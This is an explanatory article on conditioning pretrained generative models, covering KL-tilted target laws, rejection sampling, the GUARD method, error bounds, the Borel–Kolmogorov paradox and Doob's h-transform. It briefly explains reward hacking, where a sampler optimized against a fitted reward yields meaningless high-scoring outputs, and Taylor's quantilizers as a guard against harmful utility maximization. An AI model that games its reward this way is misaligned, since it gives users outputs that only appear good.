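# Steering a pretrained generative model by conditioning: measure transport, optimal transport and stochastic control

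## Generative models, events and the running example

A generative model is a program, fitted to a large collection of examples, that produces new objects of the same kind, such as images, protein structures or passages of text. Good models are expensive to train, and they produce the kinds of objects that were common in their examples. Users usually want something narrower, such as a protein that stays folded or a picture of one particular scene. Steering means getting a trained model to produce such outputs. Conditioning is an exactly defined form of steering in which we sample from the model's own distribution, restricted to the outputs that have the wanted property. The mathematics comes from related branches of probability. Measure transport studies how to turn samples of one distribution into samples of another, and optimal transport studies how to do so in the way that moves the samples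 least. Stochastic control studies how to bring a random process to a goal with the smallest push.

### Sampling without evaluating

*An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), a set of MIT course notes, describes generation as sampling because no single picture of a dog is the best one. Some pictures fit the description "a dog" better than others, and a probability distribution over all possible pictures records how likely each one is. Generating a picture means drawing at random from that distribution. Here a picture is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and a molecule of N atoms is a list of 3N coordinates. The base model is the pretrained model that a user starts from, and the base law, P, is the distribution of its outputs. P only approximates the distribution behind the training data, and conditioning acts on P,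 including its errors.

A density p(x) gives probability per unit of length or volume near x. The standard normal distribution has density 0.242 at the point 1, so a sample falls between 1 and 1.01 with probability about 0.0024. For most generative models, drawing a sample is easy and computing p(x) is hard. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, trace the difficulty to normalisation. A neural network can easily assign a positive number to every image, but those numbers must be divided by their integral over all possible images to form a density, and nobody can compute that integral in so many dimensions.

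Families of generative models differ in how precisely we can compute the probability or density of an output. In the classification by Lai and colleagues, language models that write from left to right assign an exact probability to any text, diffusion models provide a bound or an approximation, and generative adversarial networks, which turn noise into an image in one pass, provide no usable density. However, a diffusion model also has a noiseless version, described below, whose density we can compute by solving a differential equation for each image.

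Even when a model's density is known exactly, the probability of an event can be too hard to compute. An event E is a set of outputs; for a die, "even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. The conditional probability of A given E is P(A and E) divided by P(E), so a die that has landed on an even number shows a six with probability 1/3. Steering requires P(E) or a substitute for it, and for a language model P(E) is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in E. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. The model can compute the probability of any one of them, but no computer can sum the probabilities of all the harmless ones.

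One more definition concerns distance. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) of a law Q from a law P is the average, over samples from Q, of log q(x)/p(x), where q and p are the two densities:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ log q(x) − log p(x) ].

A normal variable with mean 1 and variance 1 has KL divergence 0.5 from the standard normal. KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. A coin that always lands heads has divergence log 2 ≈ 0.69 from a fair coin, but the fair coin has infinite divergence from the always-heads coin, because it can land tails, which has probability zero under the always-heads coin.

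### Three kinds of constraint

*Conditional Diffusion Models and Steering*, a chapter of lecture notes, writes the desired property as the set E = {x : c(x) ≤ 0} for some function c, and lists feasibility, semantic and safety constraints as applications.

Requiring a protein to reach a stability threshold τ is an example of the feasibility case, with c(x) equal to τ minus the stability of x. Measuring stability requires a laboratory, so designers often compute a substitute. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses pLDDT, which is the structure predictor AlphaFold2's confidence in its own prediction, averaged over the protein's amino acids. The event then becomes "pLDDT above the threshold". A sampler could condition on that event perfectly and still produce proteins that are unstable when measured in the laboratory.

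Semantic constraints require the output to match a meaning, most often given by a text prompt such as "a cat blowing out birthday candles". Because outputs can match to different degrees, an engineer can set a threshold on the matching score, which defines an event E and a hard constraint (every output must lie in E), or weight the outputs by their scores, which gives a soft constraint (better matches become more likely). Uehara and colleagues often use "conditioning" for properties determined by a classifier and "alignment" for those measured by a numerical reward, though the same algorithms work for both.

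Under a safety constraint, E contains all outputs except disallowed content, as determined by a written policy and a human or automatic judge. For most everyday requests, the base model's replies are probably already in E, whereas a demanding stability threshold may exclude nearly everything the base model generates. This difference in P(E) affects how hard the model is to steer.

### How a diffusion model turns noise into a sample

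Diffusion models learn to generate by learning to undo damage. The damage is simple. Take a clean training image z and an array ε of independent standard normal numbers, one for each number in the image, and mix them:

xₜ = aₜ·z + bₜ·ε.

Generation time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished sample). The weight aₜ rises from 0 to 1 while bₜ falls from 1 to 0; a common choice is aₜ = t and bₜ = 1 − t. With that choice, at t = 0.25, a pixel of brightness 0.8 contributes only 0.2 and the noise has standard deviation 0.75. Holderrieth and Erives also run time from noise to data, but much of the literature runs it from data to noise. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) uses one direction for diffusion models and the other for flows, so equations from different sources can differ in sign.

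Let pₜ be the density of the noisy images at time t. Its score is s(t,x) = ∇ log pₜ(x). At each point x, this vector points in the direction in which the density rises most steeply, and its length is the relative rate of increase in that direction. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the score is −(x − m)/v, which points towards the mean and grows with distance from it. The logarithm turns the normalising integral into an added term that does not depend on x, and taking the gradient removes that term. This is how diffusion models avoid the difficulty described above.

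The score can also be learned from examples. A network is trained to predict −ε/bₜ, the rescaled noise, from the noisy image xₜ. It cannot always do this exactly, because many clean images could have led to the same xₜ. The prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is the average of −ε/bₜ over those clean images, weighted by how probable each is given xₜ. Holderrieth and Erives prove that this average equals the score.

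Generation needs the noising process as a sequence of small steps. Over a short time Δ, noising moves a point x to x + Δ·f(t,x) + √Δ·g(t)·ε. Here f is the drift, the systematic part of the move (in a common design a slight shrinking towards zero), and g sets the amount of fresh noise. As Δ goes to zero the steps become a stochastic differential equation. In 1982 Brian Anderson proved that such a process, run backwards, obeys an equation of the same type, and Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, built image generation on that result. On the generation clock, with f and g taken at the matching noise level, the reverse equation reads

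dXₜ = [ −f(t,Xₜ) + g(t)²·s(t,Xₜ) ] dt + g(t) dWₜ.

The term −f undoes the systematic part of the noising, so where noising shrank the image, generation expands it. The term g²·s moves the sample towards regions where noisy images of that noise level are common. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk that starts at 0 and whose change over any stretch of time is normal, with variance equal to the length of the stretch and independent of earlier changes. Its term injects fresh noise at every step. To run the equation, a computer starts from pure noise and repeats

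new x = x + Δ·[ −f + g²·s ] + √Δ·g·ε

with the network's estimate in place of s, until t reaches 1.

Adding noise during sampling helps to produce a clean image. Lai and colleagues explain that the noise is typically strong early on, when the sample can still move between very different pictures, and fades later, when the score dominates and draws the sample onto one of them. Coarse structure therefore appears before fine detail. Steering methods intervene in this loop, mostly by adding a term to the drift.

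### The noiseless flow

Randomness along the way is optional. Song and colleagues showed that an ordinary differential equation, with no noise term, gives the samples the same distribution at every time t:

dXₜ/dt = −f(t,Xₜ) + ½·g(t)²·s(t,Xₜ).

The noiseless version is called the probability flow. Its score term has a factor of ½ because half of the score term in the stochastic version only cancels the spreading caused by fresh noise, so that half must be removed along with the noise. Holderrieth and Erives state more generally that adding noise of any strength σ to a noiseless flow leaves the distribution at each time unchanged, provided the drift also gains ½σ² times the score.

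In practice the choice of noise level still matters, because the learned score is imperfect and the steps have finite length, and engineers find the best level by trial. The noiseless version also saves computation. In experiments by Song and colleagues, a solver with adaptive steps could cut network calls by more than 90 per cent without a visible loss of quality. Following the flow also gives the density of a given image.

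Many recent image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, learn the velocity of such a flow directly, using a method called flow matching. When the noising mixes in Gaussian noise, as above, a simple formula converts between velocity and score, so a method stated for one usually works for the other.

The stochastic and noiseless processes have the same distribution of samples at each time, but they have different path laws, meaning different distributions of whole trajectories. In the noiseless process, or flow, the starting noise determines the finished image. The flow from t = 0 to t = 1 is therefore a transport map, a function T that turns samples of one distribution into samples of another. For example, T(x) = 3 + 2x turns a standard normal variable into a normal variable with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. T(x) = 3 − 2x does the same, so two distributions do not determine a unique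 map between them. The stochastic process also turns the noise distribution into the image distribution, but it is not a map because one starting point can lead to many images.

### Text, one token at a time

Most language models generate differently. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and break the probability of a text x₁, x₂, …, x_D into a product of conditional probabilities, p(x₁)·p(x₂|x₁)·p(x₃|x₁,x₂) and so on. At each step the network reads the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary; the program draws one at random, appends it and repeats until a stop token comes up. Each step's probabilities add up to one by construction, which is why the probability of a whole text is exact and cheap. The unfinished text plays the part that the noisy image plays in diffusion, with the difference that a token, once drawn, normally stays.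 (Diffusion models for text also exist.)

### A normal variable that must exceed 1

The running example is a process simple enough to check by hand: a Brownian motion Xₜ that starts at 0 at time 0 and stops at time 1. In the notation above, it has no drift and noise strength 1. A simulation with a hundred steps adds a hundred independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and their sum, X₁, is a standard normal variable. X₁ is the finished sample, and its distribution is the base law. The event E is X₁ > 1, which has probability 0.1587, so about 1,587 of 10,000 runs end in E.

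At time t the position is normal with mean 0 and variance t, which makes the score −x/t. The rule of Holderrieth and Erives, applied in reverse, then gives the noiseless flow: remove the noise, subtract half the score from the zero drift, and the velocity is x/(2t). Its solutions grow in proportion to √t. (Since all of them meet at 0, a simulation has to begin slightly after t = 0, with starting points spread over the right normal distribution.)

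A trajectory that is at 0.5 when t = 0.25 ends at exactly 1 under the flow. Under the Brownian motion, its endpoint is still random, normally distributed with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, so it may land on either side of the threshold. Similarly, a half-denoised picture under stochastic sampling, or a half-generated sentence, may or may not end up satisfying the constraint, and a steering method has to act before the outcome is determined.

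The toy process has formulas for P(E), the score, and the distribution of the endpoint from any position. In a large model, a network approximates the score, P(E) is unknown, and the only way to learn where a half-finished sample tends to end may be to finish it many times.

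## The conditioned distribution as the target of steering

For a base law P with density p and an event E with P(E) > 0, the conditioned law P(·|E) gives every set of outputs its conditional probability given E. Its density is p(x)/P(E) for x in E and zero elsewhere. The density ratio w(x), which is the new density divided by the old one at x, is therefore 1/P(E) inside E and 0 outside. If a standard normal variable is conditioned to exceed 1, for example, its density is multiplied by 6.3 above 1 and becomes zero below 1.

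Since the ratio is constant throughout E, conditioning preserves the odds between any two outputs that satisfy the constraint. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a language model is 100 times as likely to generate a sentence that places the origin of the potato in South America as one that places it in Africa. If both sentences satisfy the constraint, the odds are still 100 to 1 after conditioning.

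### Transport to a law, or reward with a penalty

Minshuo Chen's lecture notes, *Conditional Diffusion Models and Steering*, describe the goal of steering in two ways. In the first, the user names an event, and the sampler has to turn samples of the original law into samples of the law conditioned on that event, which is a measure transport problem. In the second, the user supplies a reward r(x), which is higher for better outputs, and looks for a law with a high average reward.

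Reward alone is a poor objective. The law with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, and when the reward is itself a fitted network, that output may be a meaningless image that happens to score well. Researchers call this reward hacking. The usual remedy is to charge for departure from the base law, so the problem becomes to find the law Q that maximizes

E_Q[r(X)] − λ·KL(Q‖P).

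The positive number λ is the penalty per nat of departure, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.

We can solve this problem exactly. Let Z be the average of exp(r(X)/λ) under the base law, assume that it is finite, and define the tilted law P_λ by the density

p_λ(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) / Z.

The log-ratio of q to p_λ equals the log-ratio of q to p, minus r/λ, plus log Z. Averaging over Q and multiplying by λ gives

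E_Q[r(X)] − λ·KL(Q‖P) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(Q‖P_λ).

Only the last term depends on Q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two laws agree, so the tilted law is the unique maximizer.

Uehara and colleagues treat the tilted law as the common target of the steering methods they review, and recover conditioning on a label y as a special case. With r(x) = log p(y|x) and λ = 1, the tilting factor is p(y|x), the probability a classifier assigns to the label, and by Bayes' rule, the tilted law is p(x|y). If the classifier is always certain, p(y|x) is 1 on some set E and 0 elsewhere, and the tilted law is P(·|E). A hard constraint corresponds to a reward of 0 inside E and minus infinity outside.

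With finite rewards, a tilt can only approach the conditioned law. If the reward is 1 inside E and 0 outside, the tilt multiplies the odds of E by exp(1/λ) and leaves the proportions within E unchanged. In the running example, the odds start at 0.189. A sample exceeds 1 with probability 0.34 when λ = 1 and 0.966 when λ = 0.2. When λ = 0.1, about one sample in 4,000 still violates the constraint. As λ tends to 0, the tilted law tends to P(·|E).

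The reward must be constant on E for the tilted law to converge to the conditioned law as λ shrinks to 0. With r(x) = x, for example, tilting a standard normal law gives N(1/λ, 1), whose mean goes to infinity. A reward equal to minus the squared distance from E is constant on E and decreases with distance from it. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, prove that tilts of this kind converge to the conditioned law whenever P(E) > 0. They cap the distance at a fixed level, which does not affect the limit.

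Training a model towards a tilted law can fail even when the tilted law is close to the conditioned one. Engineers often train language models on mathematics with a KL penalty and a verifier, a program that marks an answer right or wrong. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that the optimum of this objective tends to the conditioned law as λ tends to 0, and also explain why models lose variety during training. A law Q that lies entirely in E scores 1 − λ·KL(Q‖P), which is λ·KL(Q‖P(·|E)) less than the conditioned law. In the running example, a uniform draw between 1 and 2 has divergence 0.245 from the conditioned law. With λ = 0.01, it scores only 0.0024 points less than the conditioned law, while passing the verifier earns a full point. The training signal for restoring the right proportions inside E is therefore very weak.

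Kruszewski and colleagues instead trained a model's distribution Q directly towards the conditioned distribution P(·|E), using a family of divergences that ranges from KL(P(·|E)‖Q) to KL(Q‖P(·|E)). The first heavily penalizes leaving out correct answers, and the second heavily penalizes giving wrong ones. They tested the models on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Models trained with divergences near the first proved the most theorems within 256 attempts, and models trained with divergences near the second had the highest success rate on a single attempt.

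Soft targets can also be written as hard ones. In *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that any target density q whose ratio to p never exceeds some constant C is a conditioned law, provided the event may include an extra random draw. Suppose we draw x from the base law and a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and let E be the event that U ≤ q(x)/(C·p(x)). Given E, x has density q. For the pass/fail tilt with λ = 0.2, E always occurs when x is above 1 and occurs with probability exp(−5), or 0.7 per cent, when x is below 1. A theory of conditioning therefore also covers tilted laws with bounded rewards.

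### The argument for this target

Many laws satisfy a hard constraint. For instance, a language model that always returns the same harmless sentence satisfies a safety constraint. The case for P(·|E) in particular rests on three premises: the base law P is worth keeping, we want to add only the constraint, and KL(Q‖P) is the right measure of how much we have changed P. Under these premises, we should choose the law Q with the smallest KL(Q‖P) among all laws with Q(E) = 1.

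The proof takes two lines. Inside E, the conditioned density is p(x)/P(E), so log(q/p) equals the log-ratio of q to the conditioned density, minus log P(E). Averaging over Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P(·|E)) − log P(E).

The last term is the same for every Q, and the divergence before it is zero only when Q is the conditioned law. P(·|E) is therefore the unique law closest to the base law, with a divergence of −log P(E). Kim and colleagues prove this for language models and call P(·|E) the gold distribution. In the running example, the divergence is −log 0.1587 = 1.84 nats. For an event with probability one in a million, it is 13.8 nats.

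The case for keeping the base law is strongest where the base model already produces good outputs but mixes them with bad ones. Kruszewski and colleagues cite studies in which base language models, given enough attempts, already find the solutions that reinforcement learning was thought to have taught them. Conditioning keeps all of these solutions, but it cannot add outputs that have probability zero under the base law.

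Conditioning also preserves the base law's errors inside E. If a model tends to repeat a falsehood about potatoes and the constraint concerns only politeness, the odds between a polite answer that repeats the falsehood and a polite answer that doesn't stay the same. Conditioning can also make groups of outputs more unequal. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's pictures of surgeons show men and 40 per cent show women, and an aesthetic judge approves 80 per cent of the pictures of men and 40 per cent of the pictures of women. After conditioning on approval, 75 per cent show men. The odds between any two approved pictures have not changed, but the judge removed a larger share of the pictures of women. A user who wants other proportions has to specify them, for example with a reward that favours pictures of women, which changes the target law.

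Conditioning treats every member of E as equally acceptable, so if the base density falls off beyond a threshold, most samples land just past it. In the running example, half of the conditioned samples lie between 1 and 1.41. A protein designer who wants more than the minimum stability should raise the threshold or add a reward. But maximizing the reward outright can damage both the quality and the variety of the samples, so Zhu and colleagues condition on r(x) ≥ r₀ for a fixed threshold r₀. A threshold does not correct a bad reward. For example, proteins can pass a threshold on pLDDT and still prove unstable in the laboratory.

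Among laws Q that lie in E, the conditioned law minimizes KL(Q‖P) and every other measure of departure that is an average, under P, of f(q(x)/p(x)) for some convex function f. KL is the case f(u) = u·log u. For any such Q, the ratio q(x)/p(x) must average 1/P(E) over E. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f over E is then at least f(1/P(E)), and the conditioned law attains this bound because its ratio is constant on E.

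The conditioned distribution need not be the only optimum. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws give to any one event. By that measure, every law that is supported on E and has density at least as high as P's there is equally close to P, at distance 1 − P(E). The reversed divergence KL(P‖Q) is infinite for every law Q that excludes something P can produce, so it cannot rank the candidates. Measures based on how far samples have to move give a different optimum, which leaves every sample above 1 in place and moves the others to that threshold.

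### The running example in numbers

The conditioned law has density 0.242/0.1587 = 1.525 at the threshold. This number is also the conditioned law's mean, because the original law is standard normal. The linear reward r(x) = x gives the same mean when 1/λ = 1.525. The resulting law, N(1.525, 1), has a KL divergence of 1.16 nats from the original law, the least of any law with that mean. However, 30 per cent of its samples violate the constraint, and 7 per cent exceed 3, compared with 0.9 per cent under the conditioned law.

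| Law | Mean | Share below 1 | KL from the base law (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base law, N(0, 1) | 0 | 84% | 0 |
| Conditioned law | 1.525 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Uniform between 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.09 |
| Pass/fail tilt, λ = 0.2 | 1.46 | 3.4% | 1.63 |
| Linear tilt, N(1.525, 1) | 1.525 | 30% | 1.16 |
| Linear tilt, N(3.326, 1) | 3.326 | 1% | 5.53 |

A stronger linear tilt can reduce the violations to 1 per cent, but its KL divergence from the pretrained model is then three times that of the conditioned law, which has no violations. This is because the linear reward keeps pushing samples that have already crossed the threshold. Matching a desired property on average is therefore a poor substitute for requiring it of each sample.

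### Rejection sampling and its price

We can sample exactly from the conditioned law by drawing from the base model until an output lands in E, then returning that output. The probability that the first accepted output lies in A is P(A and E) times the sum of (1 − P(E))ᵏ over k = 0, 1, 2, …, where k is the number of rejected outputs before it. The sum equals 1/P(E), so this probability is P(A and E)/P(E) = P(A|E).

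The expected number of draws is also 1/P(E), or 6.3 in the running example. This is the exponential of the KL divergence, since exp(1.84) = 6.3, so each additional nat multiplies the expected number of draws by 2.7. Kim and colleagues required 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, to contain the word "amazing", and about one in 435 did. They also gave a version of GPT-2 sad story openings and required a very happy last sentence, which about one continuation in 200 had. Because rejection sampling can need so many draws, *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) changes the sampling process itself so that each run ends in E.

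We can reduce the number of draws by sampling from a better starting law Q and rejecting only what falls outside E, but the accepted samples then follow Q(·|E) instead of the target. With Q = N(1.525, 1), the average number of draws per accepted sample falls from 6.3 to 1.4, but the accepted samples have mean 2.02 instead of 1.525. If we can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x), we can correct this by accepting each x in E with probability proportional to that ratio. In the example, the corrected sampler is exact and needs 4.4 draws. For general density ratios, this correction requires an upper bound on the ratio, which according to Chen's notes is typically astronomical in high dimensions.

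Kim and colleagues chose to accept a small error. Their method, GUARD, trains a second language model Q to approximate the conditioned law, then draws from Q and rejects whatever violates the constraint. They prove that

KL(P(·|E)‖Q) = KL(P(·|E)‖Q(·|E)) − log Q(E),

where the first term on the right is the error in the accepted samples and the second is the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Training Q to reduce the left-hand side therefore limits both. In the experiments, the acceptance rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416 for "amazing" and from 0.005 to 0.306 for happy endings.

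The experiments also indicate that a sampler can satisfy the constraint but produce less varied text than the conditioned law would. Prompting Gemma to use the word "amazing" raised the acceptance rate without training, but made the texts more alike. On a measure of shared word pairs, where lower means more varied, exact conditioned samples scored 0.315, GUARD's samples 0.342 and the prompted samples 0.438. The prompted model also tended to put "amazing" near the beginning of the text, whereas under the conditioned law the word appeared fairly evenly throughout.

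Training alone cannot always close the gap. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, some conditioned laws have no efficient left-to-right sampler of the usual kind. In their example, a model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with the constraint that the solution be correct. Solutions are easy to check, but a model with exactly the conditioned law would write only solvable puzzles. One could then determine whether any puzzle is solvable by checking whether the model gives it positive probability. No known efficient algorithm can determine solvability for all puzzles.

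### How far conditioning can raise a risk

Conditioning can make an unwanted event B more likely, but only within a limit. Since the probability of "B and E" is at most P(B),

P(B|E) ≤ P(B)/P(E).

If the base model does something harmful once in 10,000 outputs and we condition on an event E with probability 1/100, the harm occurs at most once in 100 outputs. The bound is exact when E contains every harmful output. Similarly, the average of any non-negative function of the output under the conditioned law is at most 1/P(E) times its average under the base law.

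In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a proposal for safer AI agents on this bound. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility may pick a bizarre and harmful one that its utility function wrongly rates as excellent. Taylor's quantilizer instead draws at random from the best-rated fraction of some base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10 per cent, so it samples from a conditioned law with P(E) = 0.1. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that this quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, for any cost function.

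Quantilizers are also optimal among strategies with this guarantee. To bound every possible cost by a factor of 10, a strategy must keep its density ratio at or below 10. The quantilizer gets the most utility under that cap by placing the full ratio of 10 on the best-rated tenth of the actions and nothing on the rest.

The guarantee is useful only against failures that are rare under the base distribution. A LessWrong post, *when to use quantilization*, states the underlying assumption that people may forget to penalize some possible failures but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. If a failure is common under the base distribution and missing from the utility function, making it 10 times as likely may make it certain. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The factors multiply, so over ten independent choices a 0.1-quantilizer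 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution.

For most everyday safety constraints, P(E) is close to 1, so by the bound, conditioning can only slightly raise the probability of any harm that a filter misses. With P(E) = 0.99, the relative increase is at most about 1 per cent.

### How far conditioning can magnify an error

The base law only approximates the law D of the data, so conditioning the model gives P(·|E) where one would ideally want D(·|E). Suppose that the total variation distance between P and D is δ. For any event A,

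|P(A|E) − D(A|E)| ≤ |P(A and E) − D(A and E)|/D(E) + P(A|E)·|P(E) − D(E)|/D(E) ≤ 2δ/D(E),

because each of the differences in the middle is at most δ. Guo and colleagues improve the factor 2 to 3/2. We can lower it to 1 by dividing by the larger of P(E) and D(E), so that the change in normalization works in our favour.

This bound on the error after conditioning cannot be improved. Suppose E has probability 0.01 under the data, all of it on good outputs, and the model moves half of this probability to bad outputs in E but otherwise matches the data. The overall error δ is only 0.005, which a test on ordinary samples could easily miss, yet half of the conditioned samples are bad. With δ = 0.01, the error after conditioning is at most 6.3 per cent for an event as likely as the one in the running example. For an event as rare as "amazing" was for Gemma, the bound exceeds 1 and so does not limit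 the error.

Guo and colleagues also bound the error in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move the samples of one law to obtain the other. They present this bound as free of the factor 1/P(E) and therefore better suited to rare events. But it requires strong assumptions, including densities with a single, well-rounded peak. It also assumes a limit on the average of h^(−3/2) over conditioned trajectories, where h is the probability that an unfinished sample will end in E. At the start of sampling, this average is at least P(E)^(−3/2), so the bound's constant still gets worse when E is rare.

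### Constraints with probability zero

Some constraints are equalities. In image inpainting, for example, a model fills in the missing part of a photograph, and the visible pixels must keep their values. Such an event has probability zero under a continuous density, so the formula for P(A|E) gives 0/0. Every law that satisfies the constraint also has infinite KL divergence from the base law, so the closest-law argument no longer selects a target.

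One remedy is to condition on a slightly wider event than E and let the extra width shrink to zero, but the limit depends on how we widen E. Trésor and Lukashchuk give an example with two independent standard normal variables X and Y, conditioned to be equal. If we write the constraint as X − Y = 0, the density of X is proportional to exp(−x²), which is a normal density with variance 1/2 and a peak at 0. If we write it as X/Y = 1, the density is |x|·exp(−x²), which is zero at 0 and has peaks near −0.71 and 0.71.

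The difference comes from the shape of the widened event. The points with |X − Y| < ε form a strip of constant width around the diagonal. The points with |X/Y − 1| < ε form a double wedge whose width grows in proportion to |y|, so it contains relatively more of the points far from the origin. Both shapes shrink to the same line (except at the origin, where the ratio is undefined, but that point has probability zero), yet the conditional laws converge to different limits. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. *The lion in the attic* (2020) recounts the original version, in which a random point on a sphere is conditioned to lie on the equator or on a meridian. The two conditional laws differ in the usual coordinates, although a rotation carries one circle onto the other.

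*Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (2023) considers a program that directly tests whether X = Y and conditions on the result being true. For continuous variables the result is false with probability one, so the problem has no solution, and an ideal rejection sampler would run forever.

One way to avoid the paradox is to specify the conditioning variable as part of the problem. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) argues that the paradox arises only when we condition on a bare event of probability zero, and disappears when we condition on a random variable taking a given value. For inpainting, the obvious variables are the brightness values of the visible pixels, and the usual formula gives the conditional density by fixing those values in the joint density and rescaling the result. Many related problems also include measurement noise.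 Conditioning on the observed value then multiplies the base density by an ordinary likelihood, which gives a tilted law with no division by zero.

When no variable is the obvious one, Trésor and Lukashchuk ask the user to choose a distance between outputs. They then find the law closest to P in KL divergence whose average squared distance from E (capped, as before) is below some bound, and let the bound go to zero. Each bound gives a tilted law whose reward is minus the squared distance. With Euclidean distance, the constraint X = Y leads to the normal law with variance 1/2. A different distance can lead to a different law, so the user must still make a choice, but the method makes that choice explicit, and data can sometimes help decide between distances.

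An engineer who replaces an equality with a tolerance makes the same choice, often without noticing. In the example, accepting |X − Y| < 0.01 takes about 177 draws per sample, and accepting |X/Y − 1| < 0.01 takes about 314. Tightening either tolerance increases the number of draws needed but does not make the two sets of accepted samples agree.

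## Conditioning the sampling process with Doob's h-transform

To avoid discarding samples, as rejection sampling does, we can change each sampling step so that every run ends in E and the outcomes in E keep their relative probabilities under the base model. The change depends on a function h(t,x), the probability that an unfinished sample at x at time t will end in E if the base model completes it. This method is called Doob's h-transform, and Mirafzali and Marinescu trace it to a 1957 paper on Brownian motion by Joseph Doob.

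### Reweighting the steps of a chain

The derivation is easiest for a Markov chain, a process that moves in separate steps and whose next move depends only on its present state. Let P(x,y) be the probability of moving from x to y, and let the state include the number of steps taken, so that h depends on the state alone. Suppose the chain is at x and we learn that it will end in E. By the definition of conditional probability,

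P(moves to y | at x, ends in E) = P(moves to y and ends in E | at x) / P(ends in E | at x).

The denominator is h(x). In the numerator, the chain moves to y with probability P(x,y), and from y it ends in E with probability h(y), whatever route it took to get there. The conditioned chain therefore moves from x to y with probability

P(x,y)·h(y)/h(x).

For example, let E be the event of getting at least two heads in three tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, h is 1/2. It rises to 3/4 after a head and falls to 1/4 after a tail, so the conditioned first toss is heads with probability (1/2) × (3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4. After a tail, both remaining tosses must be heads, and the formula gives heads probability 1 each time. After two heads, E is certain and the third toss is fair again. Multiplying the probabilities along each successful sequence gives 1/4 for each of HHH, HHT, HTH and THH, so they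 remain equally likely, as they were before conditioning.

The transform preserves the relative probabilities of paths that end in E because its factors cancel. Along each path, every intermediate value of h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, which leaves the last value divided by the first. The last value is 1 if the path ends in E and 0 otherwise, and the first is P(E). The transform therefore multiplies the probability of every path that ends in E by 1/P(E) and removes the others. This conditions the whole path law on E, so the finished samples follow P(·|E).

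The same formula applies to a language model, whose state is the text so far. It multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the factor by which adding that token changes the probability that the finished text satisfies the constraint.

### From reweighted steps to an added drift

Over a short time Δ, a diffusion model's sampler moves from x to a point y drawn from a normal distribution with mean x + Δ·μ(t,x) and variance g(t)²·Δ, where μ = −f + g²·s is the drift of the base model. Guo and colleagues apply the same calculation to this step, multiplying the density of y by h(t+Δ,y)/h(t,x).

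Over such a small distance log h is almost linear in y, with slope ∇ log h(t,x), so the factor is close to a constant times exp((y − x)·∇ log h). Multiplying a normal density by exp(c·y) moves its mean by c times the variance and leaves the variance alone. (This is also why tilting N(0,1) with a linear reward gives N(1/λ,1).) With variance g²Δ and slope ∇ log h, the mean moves by Δ·g²·∇ log h. As Δ goes to zero, the conditioned process becomes

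dXₜ = [ μ(t,Xₜ) + g(t)²·∇ log h(t,Xₜ) ] dt + g(t) dWₜ.

Conditioning leaves the noise term and the base model's network unchanged and adds one term to the drift. This term points in the direction that most rapidly increases h, the chance of success. Since ∇ log h = ∇h/h, a given slope of h produces a larger push when success is unlikely than when it is nearly certain.

This calculation requires h to be positive and smooth, two of the conditions that *Continuous-Time Modeling of Destination-Constrained Dynamic Systems via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) sets out for the transform. A hard constraint violates both at t = 1, when h is zero outside E and jumps to 1 at its boundary. Guo and colleagues therefore first work up to a time slightly before t = 1, where they can apply Girsanov's theorem, which describes how reweighting paths changes the drift. They then let that time approach 1 and prove that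 the trajectories still end in E.

### A forecast without a trend

Along an unsteered run of the base model, h(t,Xₜ) is a forecast of success that is updated as the run proceeds. The forecast has no predictable trend, because if we expected it to rise from 0.3 to 0.4, it should already be 0.4. In the coin example, the first toss moves it from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, which average to 1/2. So h(t,Xₜ) is a martingale, a process whose expected future value always equals its present value.

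The martingale property gives an equation for h. Itô's formula, the chain rule for stochastic processes, splits the change in h(t,Xₜ) over a short time into a random part, g·∇h·dW, and a predictable part, which is dt times the left-hand side below. A martingale has no predictable part, so

∂h/∂t + μ·∇h + ½·g²·∇²h = 0,

where ∇²h is the sum of the second derivatives of h in each coordinate. The known values are those at the end: h(1,x) is 1 for x in E and 0 elsewhere. Because the solution proceeds from there to earlier times, mathematicians call this the backward equation.

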